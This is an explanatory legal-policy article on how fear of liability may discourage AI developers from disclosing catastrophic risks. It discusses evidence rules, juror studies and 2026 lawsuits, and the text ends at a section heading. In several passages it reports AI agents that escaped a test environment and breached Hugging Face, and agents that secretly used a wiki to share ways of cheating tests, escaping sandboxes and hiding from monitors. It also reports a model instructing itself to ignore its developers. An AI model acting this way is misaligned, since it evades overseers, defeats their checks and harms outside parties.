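# Legal reforms to stop fear of liability from silencing AI companies about catastrophic risk

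## How a candid statement about AI risk becomes legal exposure

Frontier developers, the term recent laws use for companies that train the most capable AI models, have warned for years that their technology could cause a catastrophe. The warnings appear in interviews with chief executives, papers by researchers, and filings that lawyers write for investors. Governments and the public have good reason to want them, because the people who build these systems often know the most about how they fail. But American courts let a plaintiff use a defendant's own words as evidence, so a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to say less. When people hold back lawful, useful speech for this kind of reason, lawyers call it a chilling effect.

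Legislators and scholars have proposed several remedies, and California and the European Union have passed relevant laws. Some remedies keep a statement out of evidence, while others bar the lawsuit, require companies to disclose risks, or protect employees who disclose them. To judge these remedies, one must understand how candor leads to liability. Candor here means saying or reporting what one believes about catastrophic AI risk, whether in public, to a government or inside the company. Suppose a chief executive tells an interviewer, "There is a 10% chance this ends in catastrophe." Two years later, somebody uses the company's model to attack a hospital network, patients die, and their families sue.

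### From the interview to the courtroom

The families' lawyers find the interview in an afternoon. They then seek related records through discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must hand over relevant documents and its witnesses must answer questions under oath. They will ask for the email in which the 10% first came up, the safety team's comments on it, and any message advising the chief executive to stop repeating it. Discovery can extend to private writing, and later plaintiffs can use what it uncovers. In May 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had to read entries from his personal diary to the jury in Elon Musk's suit against the company. Within a month Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quoted both the diary and a deposition of Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder.

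State officials can ask a company to preserve documents before anyone files a suit. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI had been "on notice of the risks". They asked the company to preserve, among much else, all materials on "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about additional safeguards in testing, and mentioned the court sanctions that could follow if it did not. They also copied the description of the tests from OpenAI's own public account of the incident and asked the company to stop running them.

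The rule against hearsay normally keeps out a statement made outside the courtroom if a party offers it to prove that what the speaker said is true. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts an opposing party's statement. Under the text in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, a plaintiff may offer a statement against a party who made it, adopted it or authorized someone else to make it. The rule also covers what the party's employee said "on a matter within the scope of that relationship and while it existed". This includes what a chief executive tells a journalist about the company's product, so the families can use the sentence against the company, and against the executive personally if they have also sued the executive. Lawyers still call such a statement an admission, although the speaker need not have conceded anything or thought the remark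 damaging.

The exemption covers only statements that a party offers against its opponent, so a defendant cannot use it to introduce its own "self-serving statements", as the UNC School of Government's *Admission of Party Opponent [Rule 801(d)]* (2025) explains for North Carolina's version of the rule. A plaintiff can use the exemption to introduce the chief executive's 10% estimate, but the company cannot use it to introduce the same executive's assurance, in another interview, that the company takes safety extremely seriously. If both remarks are in the same interview, the company can ask the court to admit the rest for completeness.

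An engineer's email to the board is easier to use against the company than the same engineer's angry post on the day after resigning. The committee note to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay* gives a statement that an agent made "after termination of employment" as its example of one admissible against the agent but not against the employer. Many AI suits are in state courts, which have their own evidence rules. California has no general counterpart to the federal clause on employees, and its courts ask instead whether the company authorized the person to speak for it.

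The hearsay question matters less because the families may not need the sentence to prove that the danger was real. They can prove that with expert witnesses and the attack itself. They need the interview to show that the company *knew* of the danger, and a statement offered only to show knowledge is not hearsay.

### Negligence, recklessness and punitive damages

To win in negligence, the families must show that the company owed them reasonable care, that it failed to take such care, and that the failure caused a harm of a kind it could have foreseen. The 10% sentence is most obviously evidence of foreseeability, since a company will struggle to call a catastrophe unforeseeable if its chief executive forecast one. The figure also affects how much care was reasonable. Under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution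 would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability. Plaintiffs seldom have the defendant's own estimate of that probability. If the probability is 10% and the loss is $10 billion, any measure that would have prevented the loss for less than $1 billion looks like one the company should have taken.

A candid statement about AI risk probably adds less to a negligence claim than executives fear. Foreseeability is judged objectively, by what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. If the published science already establishes that, the chief executive's opinion is only additional evidence. A forecast of "catastrophe" also doesn't establish that the company could have foreseen a particular attack. OpenAI is making a similar argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it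 has told the court that it had no means of knowing the shooter's plans, and that the law did not oblige it to give a warning that might have stopped the attack. The plaintiff must also prove causation, which Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects to decide the negligence claims over chatbot-linked deaths. California's test is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which an executive's remarks in an interview do nothing to prove.

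A candid statement about risk can help a plaintiff prove recklessness, which means knowingly disregarding a serious risk. The knowledge is usually the hard part to prove, because people rarely say what they know. In the count for gross negligence, the Florida Attorney General alleges "a conscious disregard or indifference to the life, safety, or rights" of the people exposed to OpenAI's conduct. In support, the state's lawyers say that OpenAI ignored precautions its own scientists had raised and that Altman pushed out GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without enough safety review.

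That wording follows Florida's statute on punitive damages, which a court awards to punish a defendant, on top of compensating the victim. Florida's lawyers have so far only reserved the right to seek them, since a plaintiff there first needs the court's permission. Elsewhere, plaintiffs seek them from the outset, from individuals as well as companies. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died in July 2025, is seeking punitive damages from three OpenAI entities and from Altman personally. At least 18 related suits were already under way in California.

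Many states require "clear and convincing" evidence for punitive damages, a higher standard than for ordinary liability. A defendant's own statement about what it knew is about the best evidence for meeting that standard. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation will be constitutional, but even an award equal to the compensation doubles what the company owes. So the chief executive's remark may have little effect on whether the company loses but substantially increase how much it pays.

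### Four kinds of candor

The same belief about risk can reach a court in several forms, and reforms treat them differently.

Public remarks by company leaders are the easiest statements to collect. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12, and their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens with pages of such remarks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk of SpaceX compares AI development to "summoning the demon". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta worries about keeping control over superintelligence. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the plaintiffs' lawyers write, and they allege that the companies *know* they have no reliable way to control their systems. That allegation is awkward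 to answer because a company can hardly call its own chief executive's warning baseless.

Altman made the most often quoted remark in June 2015. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Tamlyn Hunt, who sued OpenAI in Hawaii in 2025, quotes Altman as saying that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and that people would build great companies before then. Hunt adds that Altman was probably joking. The Florida and San Francisco complaints omit "sort of", and the San Francisco plaintiffs write that Altman "announced" it. Because Altman made the remark half a year before OpenAI launched, a court might admit it against Altman but not against the company, at least not as proof that the remark is true.

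Published safety documents are often more useful to a plaintiff than dramatic public warnings. Florida's lawyers quote OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that with unsafe input the model might produce content "such as giving advice on committing crimes", and conclude that OpenAI has known of the problem for years. Because the report names a particular hazard, it fits a case about a shooting far better than a warning about the end of the world does. Plaintiffs can also measure a company's conduct against its own safety framework. The state's lawyers point out that OpenAI's framework called for extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, and they allege that GPT-4o got a single week of testing. Filings for investors can also be used against a company, even though securities law pushes companies to disclose risks in them. Anthropic filed an amended prospectus on November 10,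 2026, with a passage on AI accidents too large for the insurance industry to cover, and the passage appeared in the nonprofits' complaint two days later.

Even if a company's report to a government is confidential, plaintiffs can ask for the company's copy in discovery unless a statute protects it. The official who reads the report may also have the power to sue. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion enforce consumer-protection and privacy laws, and they told the company that it might have broken some of those laws.

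An employee who makes a disclosure mainly fears losing their job, while the company fears that the employee's words may be used against it in a lawsuit. Protecting the employee does not remove the company's fear. Plaintiffs readily quote such statements. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), over injuries to a ChatGPT user, quotes an insider's line that "we basically failed at the process" and Sutskever's description of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". Florida's lawyers use both quotations and add two statements by Jan Leike, who led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI. In an email, Leike told the board that safety came third, behind products and capabilities, and he made much the same point in a post when he left the company in May 2024.

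A court would probably treat those two statements differently at trial. If Florida obtains the email itself, and Leike sent it while still employed, a federal court would treat it as OpenAI's own statement. The post is less likely to be admitted. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued in Musk's suit, excluded as hearsay a series of posts that a former OpenAI executive made about leaving on May 17, 2024. The date and subject match those of Leike's post. But the judge did allow a former board member to testify about an article she had co-written. A plaintiff who wants a former insider's views can usually question the insider under oath.

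### The cost of candor

A rough sum makes it easier to compare reforms. The formula below is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers in it are invented:

> cost of candor = p × D × (q1 − q0) + extra punitive damages and penalties − legal benefits of speaking

Here p is the chance of a harm that leads to a lawsuit, and D is the damages. The company's chance of losing the suit is q0 if it stayed silent and q1 if it made the statement. The cost of candor is the extra legal loss the company expects from speaking rather than staying silent.

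Suppose p is 1%, D is $10 billion, q0 is 30% and q1 is 40%. Then p × D × (q1 − q0) is 0.01 × $10 billion × 0.10, or $10 million. Here p is the chance that this one company has to answer for a harm in court, which is different from the chief executive's 10% guess about the fate of the world.

The silent company still expects to lose 0.01 × $10 billion × 0.30, or $30 million, compared with $40 million for the candid one. Three quarters of the candid company's expected loss comes from building a dangerous product, and the other $10 million comes from having said it was dangerous. A reform that eliminated the whole $40 million to protect candor would be a large concession, because it would also remove the $30 million in expected liability for the product itself.

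A candid statement can easily add more to a company's expected liability through punitive damages than through ordinary damages. Suppose that, once the harm has happened, the statement raises the chance of a punitive award from 5% to 10%. If the award equals the compensation, the statement adds 0.01 × $10 billion × 0.05, or $5 million, to expected liability. If the award is three times the compensation, the statement adds $15 million, which is more than its effect on ordinary damages.

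The number that deserves most suspicion is the gap between q1 and q0, because it depends on what else the jury will see. After ten years of executives talking about extinction, one more such interview may add a single percentage point, which costs $1 million. An internal memo that names the exact weakness through which the hospital attack later came might add thirty points, or $30 million. If that is right, vague alarm is cheap and specific warnings are expensive, though the specific ones are what a regulator or a hospital could act on. (Under strict liability, where the company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, q1 and q0 lie closer together.)

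### Why the exposure is smaller than it looks

A plaintiff can quote a chief executive in a complaint without a judge's permission, but getting the quotation before a jury is harder, and one court has already kept talk of extinction out of a trial. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused the company and Altman of betraying its charitable mission, and called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as an expert on AI. Local News Matters reported that at a hearing on March 13, 2026, OpenAI's lawyer objected in particular to a figure of 1 to 3% a year over ten years for the existential risk from AI. That compounds to roughly 10 to 26% over the decade, and the low end is about what the hypothetical chief executive said. The lawyer argued that the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors worry about themselves and their families.

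In the March 25 order, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers admitted three of Russell's opinions: that AI is a transformative technology, that it brings substantial risks unless people learn more about controlling it, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it regardless. The judge barred the fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody addressed them adequately. One reason was hearsay, because Russell cited other people's probabilities of human extinction without adopting them, and an expert may not simply pass on what others have said. The other was Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The judge applied the rule to the opinion so far as it rested on "unsupported assertions of such probabilities". The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that Russell's opinions were irrelevant.

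Musk's lawyers tried again on April 30, and this time the judge addressed what the case was about. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told them, adding that a federal court might hold such a trial one day, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). The jury still heard about some of AI's risks. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that Russell told jurors about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and users who develop psychosis, and that Musk mentioned "extreme concerns" about AI from the witness stand. Musk lost the case and promised to appeal, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

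An AI company can take only limited comfort from this ruling, because it could not raise the hearsay objection to its own estimate. It could still object under Rule 403, and a court might well treat a chief executive's 10% with no method behind it as an unsupported assertion. But Musk's suit was about a charity's promises. In a suit about safety, the same statement would be stronger evidence, so the risk of prejudice would have to be greater to keep it out. In the hospital case, the judge could plausibly exclude statements about the end of the world but let the families' lawyers read the jury the email about hospital networks.

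A seller that knows of a danger and does not tell its users may also be liable, for failure to warn. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes such a claim by the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide after a long conversation with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI failed to warn users about "known or knowable dangers" of psychological dependency. If the duty covers knowable dangers, a company cannot escape liability simply by never writing the danger down. In the formula, a duty to warn raises q0. If it raises q0 above q1, speaking costs the company less than silence, even without counting other benefits, such as being able to show a jury that the company found the problem, reported it and acted.

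A warning helps the defence only if it covers the relevant danger. Florida's lawyers cite the defendants' talk of extinction to argue that ChatGPT is defectively designed, and they also accuse OpenAI of never warning users that the chatbot might suggest self-harm or violence. These claims are consistent, because a remark about the end of humanity may help to prove that the company knew its technology was dangerous and still be useless as a warning to a teenager's parents. In the hospital case, even a precise warning to customers would do little for the defence, because the patients who died were not customers and never agreed to any risk.

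D is in practice zero for human extinction, the outcome that worries the executives most, because no lawsuit would follow it. The exposure comes from smaller disasters. Florida's case is about suicides, shootings and teenagers' compulsive chatting, and the attorneys general wrote their letter about a computer intrusion. A company is therefore most likely to pay for its most serious warning in a case about something else, where a judge also has the most reason to keep the warning out of evidence.

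Suits filed before the harm occurs are an exception, and they have become more ambitious. Hunt asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company could show adequate safety measures. OpenAI replied that regulating AI is a political question for Congress and the president. Florida's case returned to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). The state then asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing what the state calls a "reckless, unacceptably risky product" without safeguards approved by a third party (Slashdot, *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*, 2026). In November, the nonprofits sued to block model development at five companies (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, 2026).

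The formula works badly for these cases because an injunction can block a company's next model without any award of damages and before any catastrophe occurs. The chief executive's sentence would also matter much more in such a case than in the hospital suit. A plaintiff who wants a court to prevent a future catastrophe has to prove that one is likely enough, and the developers' own forecasts are among the few pieces of direct evidence.

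## Evidence that fear of liability keeps companies quiet

The hospital example shows why a company might withhold a warning, but it isn't evidence that companies do. The best evidence comes from cybersecurity, where lawyers have told researchers how they avoid putting findings in writing. Studies of cars and chemicals provide less direct evidence. The AI evidence consists of a few incidents from 2026, each with several possible explanations.

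The experiments study jurors, so they can help show whether a candid document makes a company pay more in court, but not whether companies write and say less for that reason.

### Do juries punish a company for knowing?

For *Corporate Risk Analysis*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi (2000) asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service whether they would award punitive damages over a fatal defect in a car. In the main versions of the scenario, the company had decided against a safer electrical design that would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life saved. A court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation. Viscusi varied what the company had done before making its decision. The results below come from *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi 2015) and include a follow-up with 206 more people.

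| What the company had done | Jurors favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $800,000 | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure at the time | no lower | $10 million |
| Follow-up: a staff engineer's analysis that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
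| Follow-up: an analysis, plus an account of how earlier ones had made the company's cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

The company that fared worst had followed the government's own method and valued each life at $3 million. The safety change it rejected would have cost $4 million per life saved, so under Learned Hand's formula the company was not even negligent. Yet the median award against it was ten times the award against a company that had done no analysis. Viscusi suspects that jurors treated the $3 million as a figure their awards had to exceed.

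The rise from $1 million to $3.5 million is harder to call a bias. In the version without an analysis, the company thought the risk was insignificant, while the companies with an analysis knew roughly how many people would die, so some jurors may have been applying the law on recklessness. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a reply to Viscusi, MacCoun writes that the result might reflect faulty reasoning or a real disagreement between economists and ordinary people about blame. MacCoun also warns that such simulations can show that a bias exists but cannot measure its size in actual trials.

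Real jurors also deliberate, unlike Viscusi's respondents, but that may not help the company. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of some twenty experiments by Viscusi and others, reports that deliberation made awards larger and less predictable. The findings also differ slightly on how an analysis affects punitive awards. Viscusi wrote in 2000 that it made them more frequent, while the 2015 summary reports a change only in their size.

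The version with the staff engineer's unused analysis is probably the closest match for AI, because safety staff often write warnings that executives do not act on. The median award tripled in that version. The share of jurors who wanted to punish rose by four points, but that rise means little because the group had just over a hundred people.

Some real verdicts look much like the experiment. In 1973 a General Motors engineer calculated that preventing all fuel-fed fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car to the company. In a later case over a burning Chevrolet Malibu, the plaintiffs said that GM could have moved the fuel tank for $8.59, and in 1999 the jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages. Viscusi reports that after an earlier trial in Georgia, which ended in a $101 million award, jurors kept telling an interviewer that "they knew". Another verdict awarded $250 million in punitive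 damages against Chrysler over a door latch that it had declined to replace with a part costing 50 cents more per vehicle. Viscusi used that case to introduce the original experiment.

Those figures overstate what the companies paid. A judge cut the Malibu award to about $1 billion, and appeals courts threw out the Georgia and Chrysler awards. The $10 million in the experiment is 12.5 times the compensation, more than the Supreme Court's 2003 guidance normally allows. And nobody has counted the trials in which a risk analysis helped the company win. Still, executives and their lawyers remember the original awards more easily than the later rulings that reduced or overturned them.

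Viscusi thinks the car makers learned from these cases. In the 1970s and 1980s, all the major American manufacturers studied the costs and risks of safety features in detail. In 2014, GM recalled cars with faulty ignition switches, which had caused 13 documented deaths. The 315-page report that GM commissioned mentioned no safety studies of the switch or any other part of the vehicle, and the company had told its officials to avoid the word "defect". The timing fits Viscusi's account, but GM also had ordinary reasons to avoid finding defects, since a recall is expensive whether or not anyone sues. Staying quiet didn't save GM money either, because regulators fined it $35 million, the legal maximum, for failing to report the problem, and its recalls grew to 29 million vehicles.

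### Choosing not to find out

A company that fears what its records might reveal can decline to do the research. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) argues that American liability law makes this the rational choice for makers of toxic products. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical needs scientific evidence that the chemical caused it, and the manufacturer is in the best position to run the studies. If it doesn't run them, the victim usually has no case, because nobody else is likely to do the work. If it runs them and finds a hazard, it has paid for evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. Courts also don't reliably protect a manufacturer whose testing was exemplary.

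Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, but this is weak evidence about the effect of liability. Testing costs money, and Wagner also blames markets and regulators for failing to demand it, so the figure might have been nearly as high if nobody could sue. Wagner wrote in a footnote that apparently no one had studied how liability rules affect testing for delayed harms. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2024) cites work by other academics, mostly on biomedical products, that documents how companies manipulate the scientific record. That work is better evidence of motive, but it doesn't estimate how much liability has reduced research.

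The argument applies to only some kinds of AI risk. Wagner limited it to harms that emerge slowly and have many possible causes, and said it may fail where an injury is immediate or can clearly be traced to one product. A user's gradual dependence on a chatbot resembles the slow chemical injury, but an attack on a hospital network does not, because investigators may be able to trace it through server logs. A developer that wanted to limit its liability would therefore gain more by not studying its users' mental health than by not testing whether its model can hack.

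### Findings that stay off paper

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who handle data breaches. After a breach, a company usually hires investigators to work out how the attackers got in. All 23 lawyers interviewed said they did not always encourage the investigators to write a report, and about half said their standard practice was to tell them not to. One investigator estimated that fewer than 5% of cases had a formal report, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

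The lawyers said openly that this was because a plaintiff can obtain such a report in discovery unless it falls under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, or a related protection for documents prepared for litigation. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report, even though lawyers had commissioned it. One lawyer recalled getting written reports in about 75% of cases before the ruling and in at most 25% afterward. Another had received none since. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire*, courts have continued to order companies to disclose these reports.

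Those recollections are the closest thing to a natural experiment in this literature, because the legal risk rose on a known date and there is no obvious reason why competition or reputation would have changed at the same time. If the 75% estimate is even roughly right and other lawyers behaved similarly, the effect is large.

Many of the lawyers thought that an oral briefing was good enough, but the investigators mostly disagreed. They said that without a written report, a company's technical staff have no document to use when arguing for a bigger security budget, and new staff have none to read. They also said that lawyers get recommendations wrong when passing them on by word of mouth, and that some recommendations, such as a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block, have to be written down. The lawyers especially disliked written recommendations. One of them imagined a client that receives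 nine, adopts three, and then suffers an attack that one of the other six would have stopped. Several lawyers said that they were more willing to allow a full report when the client had behaved well, so the worst failures are the least likely to be documented.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They did not interview in-house lawyers, who might have reported other motives. Some interviewees said that law firms that depend on referrals from insurers exaggerate the danger of disclosure, partly to keep control of the investigation. Most breaches lead to no lawsuit, and few of the suits succeed, so the lawyers may be overreacting, but even an overreaction would silence their clients.

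The researchers found much less sign of trouble before a breach. Courts rarely protect routine security audits and tests from discovery, and several lawyers said they tried to prevent unflattering ones. But there was only limited evidence that this was distorting companies' security work, and the researchers left such documents out of the new legal privilege they proposed. This makes sense because the cost of candor depends on p, the chance of a harm that leads to a lawsuit, which is small before a breach and much higher afterward. AI companies, too, would probably become most guarded just after something has gone wrong.

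### Meta's research on young users

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had interfered with studies of children's safety in virtual reality. Meta replied that the researchers' documents were selectively chosen, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, since 2022. A court filing by US school districts, made public two months later, alleged that Meta had dropped a 2020 project after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it had stopped the project because the method was flawed.

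The strongest evidence about motive comes from an October 2025 ruling by a judge in the District of Columbia that privilege did not protect certain messages from Meta's lawyers. The lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers in order to reduce the company's liability. The ruling settled only whether the other side could see the messages, but a legal department is rarely on record connecting research to liability so directly.

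On March 25, 2026, a day after a verdict in New Mexico, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). Meta appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July (the Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). On August 6, a New Mexico court ordered the company to pay $567 million to address harms to young people (the Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, which ended another trial and settled the claims of 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

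A general counsel at an AI company could draw opposite lessons from this. Plaintiffs can use internal research as evidence, which is a reason to do less of it. But if the company suppresses research, plaintiffs can accuse it of concealment, which may anger a jury more than the findings would have. The $17 billion doesn't show which lesson is right, because a settlement amount doesn't reveal how much any particular piece of evidence contributed to it.

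### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed a breach on July 16, 2026. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, unaware that its own AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, were behind the breach. OpenAI found evidence of their role on July 20 and announced it on July 21, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

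In late August OpenAI published a 37-page account of the breach, together with a 91-page analysis by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Many data-breach lawyers would have advised against putting any of this in writing. But OpenAI let the outside groups examine only the week from July 7 to 13, and critics said this ruled out a truly independent investigation.

On September 4, Reuters reported that in an earlier incident OpenAI's agents had taken over a nearly abandoned German wiki and used it as a message board, where they swapped tips on cheating in the company's tests. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), company officials had known about it for weeks and kept it secret while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Nolan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly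 used a German wiki website* that unnamed employees told Reuters executives had pressured them to keep quiet.

OpenAI's legal team also allegedly discouraged an investigation. A spokesperson denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Nolan also reports a denial that company lawyers had pressured the employees. Neither denial covers the executives. The allegation remains unproven because no published document establishes what the lawyers advised.

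The dates give a reason to suspect a legal motive. The agents began writing to the wiki on May 24. Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared there on June 21, and the agents' edits stopped the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The independent researchers who uncovered the episode concluded that OpenAI employees had probably found the agents and shut them down. The core of the attack on Hugging Face began on July 8. If the researchers are right, someone at OpenAI had by then known for more than two weeks that agents under test had been secretly coordinating on an outside website. A plaintiff could cite that as evidence of recklessness. By August 3, the state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records.

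OpenAI's innocent explanation is that it treated the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning behavior its developers did not intend, which it has traditionally reported in research publications. The Hugging Face breach was a security incident with an outside victim, so OpenAI followed the usual process for such incidents. That distinction is real, but it doesn't explain the reported pressure on employees or OpenAI's response to Congress. After the breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer.

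A company that feared either lawsuits or embarrassment might well have handled the two incidents as OpenAI did. OpenAI disclosed the breach within a day, although it had a victim who could sue, and said nothing about the wiki episode, which did little measurable damage. This contrast doesn't rule out a legal motive. Hugging Face had already announced the breach and was investigating it, so OpenAI had little prospect of keeping its role secret, and a failed attempt would have looked terrible in court, whereas hardly anyone was watching the wiki.

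On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six further incidents, the earliest from the previous October, and published a framework for reporting others. Under the framework, as described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee may flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve outside parties, go on a slower track. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership.

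The framework is voluntary. US laws passed so far did not require OpenAI to report either the wiki incident or the breach, though the company did send the European Commission a report on the wiki. The framework also allows delay for legal and security reasons. The cases on the slower track are the most likely to have victims who could sue, so the commitment is weakest in the cases where a company would most fear liability.

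### Other reasons for silence

Fear of lawsuits does not stop AI companies from discussing danger. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, yet in September Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, told Axios that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed". That statement would be very useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. The executives quoted in the nonprofits' November complaint had been making such remarks for years, even as the number of suits grew.

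One could reply that fear of liability discourages companies from disclosing specific findings, since general warnings carry little legal risk. That fits the wiki episode, but it fits the six later disclosures less well because they were specific. In one, a model searched public code for leaked access keys. In another, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI published the six disclosures while states were suing and investigating it, but only after Reuters had exposed the wiki incident and further silence had become risky. The earliest of the six incidents had gone unreported for about eleven months.

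Several other motives could have produced the same silence:

- **Competition.** OpenAI was bringing out a new model, Astra, when the wiki story broke, and its own researchers had warned that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. News of agents cheating on tests and hiding from moderators would not have helped the launch.
- **Share sales.** A company that is preparing to sell shares to the public has reasons to avoid alarming investors. Anthropic was in that position in November 2026. Securities law also requires it to disclose some risks, so a share offering can push either way.
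- **Security.** The agents on the wiki traded methods for escaping the restricted environments in which OpenAI tested them. Publishing such methods before the company had fixed the weaknesses could have helped attackers, or other agents.
- **Reputation and politics.** Executives were already dealing with one embarrassing incident. Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November.

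A company may also stay silent because it doesn't know that anything has happened. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after the event, because its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. Nothing suggests that OpenAI kept the monitoring weak to avoid liability, as Wagner's argument might predict, and the company has since strengthened it.

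These motives are hard to separate from fear of liability, because lawsuits damage a company's reputation and worry its investors. It is reasonable to think that liability makes AI companies more guarded about specific failures, but there is no good estimate of how much. The wiki incident would make sense even if OpenAI's lawyers had given no advice about it.

### How to separate the causes

A study of published statements cannot count the statements that companies held back. Researchers would need a company's internal list of incidents and findings to work out what share it disclosed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance, recommends mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and an anonymized government database for voluntary reports. The database would help, but companies may keep their worst incidents out of it for the same reasons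 they keep them out of the press.

The study would also need one motive to change while the others stay the same. Suppose a state passes a use restriction, so that a company's public account of an incident can no longer serve as evidence against it. Publishing the account would still embarrass the company and help its competitors. If companies in that state then publish more than similar companies elsewhere, liability was probably holding them back. The opposite change would let companies report in secret but leave plaintiffs free to obtain the reports in discovery. If reporting then rises, embarrassment or competition mattered more. To test whether security concerns keep companies quiet, researchers could check whether they publish once they have fixed the weakness. To test the effect of a planned share sale, they could check whether companies become more open after the offering.

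There may be too few frontier AI incidents for this kind of study. Detecting a rise in the disclosure rate from 30% to 50% by the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% level) would require about 93 incidents in each group. The Hugging Face breach, the wiki incident and the six incidents disclosed in September total only eight. Researchers could instead give a few hundred corporate lawyers the same fictional incident, vary the legal protection, the publicity and the timing of a share offering, and ask each lawyer what the company should publish. MacCoun's warning about Viscusi's experiment would also apply to this experiment.

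The most direct evidence would be the legal advice a company received when it decided to stay silent, but attorney-client privilege usually keeps that advice secret. Emails in which executives discuss other motives for silence, such as competition or bad publicity, can come out in an ordinary lawsuit. The public record therefore probably understates how often companies stay silent because they fear liability.

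## Laws that keep risk disclosures from being used in court

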